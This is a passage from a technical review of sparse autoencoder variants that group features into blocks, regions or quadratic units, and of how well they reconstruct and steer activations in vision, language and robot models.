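To steer along a curve with an ordinary dictionary, a researcher first has to find the group of features that represents it. The researcher can instead build the groups into the autoencoder before training, so that each unit is a block of several directions that turns on or off as a whole.

### Block sparsity

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues derive this design from the view that an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds. They divide the dictionary into blocks of $b$ directions each. If $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coordinates, the best code for an activation $x$ minimises

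$$\frac12\Big\lVert x-\sum_g D_g z_g\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of blocks with } z_g\neq 0)$$

The penalty counts active blocks instead of active directions, so it is the same for every position inside an active block. Fel and colleagues prove that this penalty gives the most probable code under three assumptions: each block is active independently with a small probability, all positions within a fixed radius are equally likely, and the remaining error is random noise.

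Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large dictionary, so they tested three approximations:

- The vanilla version computes all the coordinates with a trained linear encoder, keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norm (the length of $z_g$), and sets the rest to zero.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the $k$ largest blocks, but the directions within each block must be perpendicular, and the encoder reuses the decoder's directions with one learned scaling factor.
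- The group lasso version subtracts a threshold $\theta$ from the norm of every block and removes the blocks that fall below zero. Training also penalises the sum of the norms.

A block of two directions is enough to represent the idealised weekday circle. All seven days have the same norm, so the block is equally likely to be selected on any day, and its two coordinates identify the day. Because the coordinates can be negative, the block doesn't need the third direction that an ordinary sparse autoencoder needs. But the block can also represent points off the circle, including its centre, so an edit confined to the block can still leave the circle.

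### Tests on known shapes

Fel and colleagues first tested these designs on sums of known shapes, including line segments, circles, spheres and tori. They matched each shape to the block whose activity best predicted the shape's presence and measured how much of its variance that block reconstructed. The three designs averaged 0.93 to 0.97, close to the best possible score of 0.99, while a TopK autoencoder scored about 0.53.

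Much of the gap is probably due to the scoring. A single direction can account for at most half the variance of a circle or a third of the variance of a sphere. If each TopK feature counted as a separate block, as the description of the test suggests, it could not have scored much higher on curved shapes. The synthetic data also follow the model from which the researchers derived the method. The test shows that training can find the right groups without labels, but it doesn't show that the TopK features lack the information.

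The same test included two methods designed for language models. SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026 to find manifolds without labels, scored about 0.71. Allowing negative coordinates and selecting blocks by their norm raised this to 0.85. A mixture of factor analysers scored 0.38. It treats each activation as a point in one region instead of a sum of several points, so it performs poorly when several shapes are present at once. Adding up the contributions of its regions raised the score to 0.88.

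### Block size in vision models

The real networks in this study are all vision models. Fel and colleagues used DINOv3, a model that learns from images without labels, for the main measurements. With the number of active blocks fixed, larger blocks always reconstructed its activations better because each block had more coordinates. They therefore compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. This total includes the bits for the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary.

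Most of the bits saved come from listing active blocks instead of individual directions. Suppose a dictionary has 8,192 blocks of three directions each, and 16 blocks are active. Listing the active blocks takes about 164 bits. An ordinary dictionary with the same 24,576 directions, 48 of them active, needs about 497 bits because any combination of directions is possible. Using blocks is worthwhile only if the directions in a block tend to be active together.

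For DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary width and number of active blocks tested, and blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest. The researchers required each description to capture 80% of the variance, which was enough for image classification and segmentation to work almost normally.

They also gave blocks up to 16 directions and measured how many each block used. The average levelled off near three. This figure is a stable rank, the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, and it can be much lower than the number of dimensions the block's output spans. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, separate neurons respond to curved lines at different angles, and a single block covered all the angles. The block's contribution traced a circle with smaller ripples, and the three strongest waves held 59%, 18%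 and 12% of the variance. Each wave takes two dimensions, so 89% of the variance needs six. If the first wave splits evenly between its two dimensions, the stable rank is only about 3.4, so a typical value of two to four can understate how many directions a curve needs.

To test steering, the researchers trained blocks on SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They prompted it for a pretzel and held one block at a naturally occurring position during four steps of generation. Different positions gave different kinds of pretzel. For blocks related to hats, men and coffee, they fitted a flexible grid to the natural positions and generated an image at each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar images, although the grid's axes had no clear meaning. The evidence is mainly example images, so it shows little about how much better blocks are than ordinary features for steering.

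Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would work less well for language, because language may have hierarchical or temporal structure that separate blocks do not describe.

### Blocks in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi tried a similar design on language models in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their autoencoder also selects blocks by norm. It adds a penalty on the nuclear norm of each block's reconstruction map, which encourages blocks to use fewer dimensions than they have.

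A synthetic experiment illustrates why blocks might help. Halving the number of active directions in a TopK autoencoder from 64 to 32 raised the number of features sharing each 16-dimensional concept from about 32 to 647, while the number for four-dimensional concepts stayed near eight. Allowing fewer active directions therefore fragments concepts much more when they have many dimensions.

The main comparison used layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Each autoencoder had 24,576 directions, with about 120 active at a time. The new design grouped its directions into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active at a time. The researchers measured absorption, which happens when a general feature fails to fire because more specific features have taken over part of its role. For example, a weekday feature might not fire on "Tuesday" if a separate Tuesday feature does.

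| Measure | Best ordinary autoencoder | Blocks of six |
|---|---|---|
| Language model performance kept | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters of words | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption, ten families such as weekdays | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The first-letter result is the fairest of the three results that favour blocks, because Dalili and Mahdavi scored single directions in every autoencoder. For the ten families, they compared whole blocks with single features. With blocks of two directions, average absorption for the families rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary autoencoder.

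The test of identifying family members also favours blocks. It used up to six ordinary features, but these were selected for how well they detected the whole family. A feature that fires only on Tuesday helps identify the day but is poor at detecting weekdays in general, so this rule would tend to exclude it. Selecting the six features that best distinguish the days would be a stronger comparison.

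In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, two blocks contributed most to the representation of months, compared with 12 features in an ordinary dictionary. Inside the stronger block, the average activations for the months formed a complete ring in calendar order. This is closer to capture than anything found in the ordinary dictionaries for Llama.

For steering, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the blocks that best detected months and weekdays in Mistral 7B. Removing the month block's subspace from the activation reduced the probability that the next word was a month from 86% to 41%. In prompts where a month was unlikely, adding a vector from the block raised the probability from 6% to 79%. Vectors from the weekday block, or random vectors of the same length, raised it to at most 8%. The weekday block gave similar results.

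These results show that the blocks influence the output, but the main comparison does not include ordinary features. The experiment also measures the total probability of all months, so it does not test whether moving around the ring changes the output from March to April. Adding one fixed vector is still linear steering, even when the vector comes from a block.

### Regions of activation space

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used mixtures of factor analysers on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. This older statistical method divides the activation space into overlapping regions. In region $k$, an activation has the form

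$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre and $W_k$ contains ten directions of variation around it. The researchers trained models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations each.

Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", while others covered broader subjects such as film genres. Within the "National" region, different directions favoured words about sports leagues and about government committees. Larger themes often spanned several neighbouring regions. For 61% of the regions examined, at least one of the three nearest neighbours had the same theme. The method therefore also splits large concepts into pieces, though each piece has its own local directions.

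Both the centres and the directions within regions carried information that the language models use. In RAVEL tests on Gemma, edits to a city's continent succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 72% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Editing only the centres worked equally well. But in a multiple-choice task, restricting edits to the centres reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%. The position of an answer in the list seems to depend on finer variation within a region.

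Shafran and colleagues also compared steering directly with published sparse autoencoder features. They moved the activation towards a region's centre,

$$x' = (1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu_k$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For ordinary features, they added the decoder direction in the usual way. They tested 250 random centres or features in each setting, continued the phrase "I think that", and had a language model rate the text for the concept and for fluency. Steering towards centres roughly doubled the median score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, although it did not help at Llama's layer 8. Prompting and ReFT-r1, which both start from a named concept, still did better.

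This is the most direct comparison of steering in a language model among these studies, but several differences could explain the result. Moving towards a centre keeps the activation between two fairly natural points, while adding a direction can push it far outside the usual range. The labels also came from different procedures, with those for ordinary features taken from Neuronpedia, and Jørgensen and Hansen had found that better labels can greatly improve measured steering. The test didn't measure whether the text followed an instruction or use the directions within regions. It therefore supports steering towards a typical activation more than steering along a curve.

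### Quadratic units

A bilinear autoencoder represents a curved shape with an equation. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, proposed units whose activations depend on products of pairs of numbers in $x$. Combining these units gives expressions of the form

$$z = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j\cdot x)^2$$

where each $v_j$ is a direction and $\lambda_j$ is its weight. For a circle of radius $r$ centred on the origin, two perpendicular directions with weights of 1 give $z = r^2$ at every point. The unit's activation indicates that the circle is present, and the projections onto the two directions give the position on it.

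The autoencoder reconstructs the table of all pairwise products of the numbers in $x$, so it can't distinguish $x$ from $-x$. But researchers can find a unit's directions from its weights alone and then project activations onto them to see the shape. Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for different uses of "new". Other units, such as one for negated verbs, looked more linear.

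Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, applied a later version to the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. They compared units with one squared direction, units with sparse combinations of squared directions, and units with no such restriction. Reconstruction improved at each step, but this is weak evidence for curved concepts because each type includes the previous one as a special case and so has more freedom to fit the data. Five dimensions were enough to describe most of the sparse combinations well.

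Changing the sparsity penalty changed most of the individual units, with only 15% to 50% agreement between autoencoders. The spaces the units spanned agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity levels were similar. Even with larger units, then, different training runs can divide the same space differently. Dooms and colleagues leave steering to future work.

### Finer control of robots

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares blocks with ordinary features more closely, in models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. The researchers trained both types of autoencoder on the same 52 million activations, with the same method except for block size.

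In one experiment, they told a robot to put one object in a basket but edited the features at the object's name to make the robot choose another. The robot put the substituted object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials with blocks of three directions, compared with 45 with ordinary features. The trials covered only three pairs of objects and used one selected set of features for each change from one object to another.

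Results for blocks were less favourable when the researchers edited the image tokens. They chose features on some scenes, tested them on others, and measured how much of the effect of replacing the full activation the edits reproduced. Ordinary features reproduced 97% and blocks 85%. The edits used about 36 ordinary features or 20 blocks, but 20 blocks contain about 60 coordinates. Blocks therefore reduced the number of units a person had to choose, but not the number of coordinates edited.

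### The cost of larger units

Researchers must choose the block size before training, but concepts in the same model may need different sizes. A block that is too small still splits a curve, and one that is too large can also capture unrelated variation. Dalili and Mahdavi's penalty only partly solved this problem. On synthetic data, it reduced the effective dimension of blocks matched to one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2. Blocks matched to eight-dimensional concepts kept an effective dimension of 7.9.

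For concepts that lie along one direction, a larger block adds coordinates with little benefit. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that language models build their representations from such directions. Their theory predicts that larger dictionaries should keep the most common features of smaller ones. In two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary tested, up to 131,000. This is good evidence that many features don't keep splitting as dictionaries grow, but it doesn't establish that they are one-dimensional concepts, since Gurnee and colleagues found that tiles of the character-count curve also stayed similar across dictionary sizes.

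Blocks can also combine concepts that a person would want to control separately. One GPT-2 block of six directions responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the block. The block's norm indicates only that the text mentions a time. To steer towards Tuesday, someone has to find the position for Tuesday within the block, most simply by averaging labelled examples. The individual coordinates help little, because rotating the directions within a block changes every coordinate but not the reconstruction.
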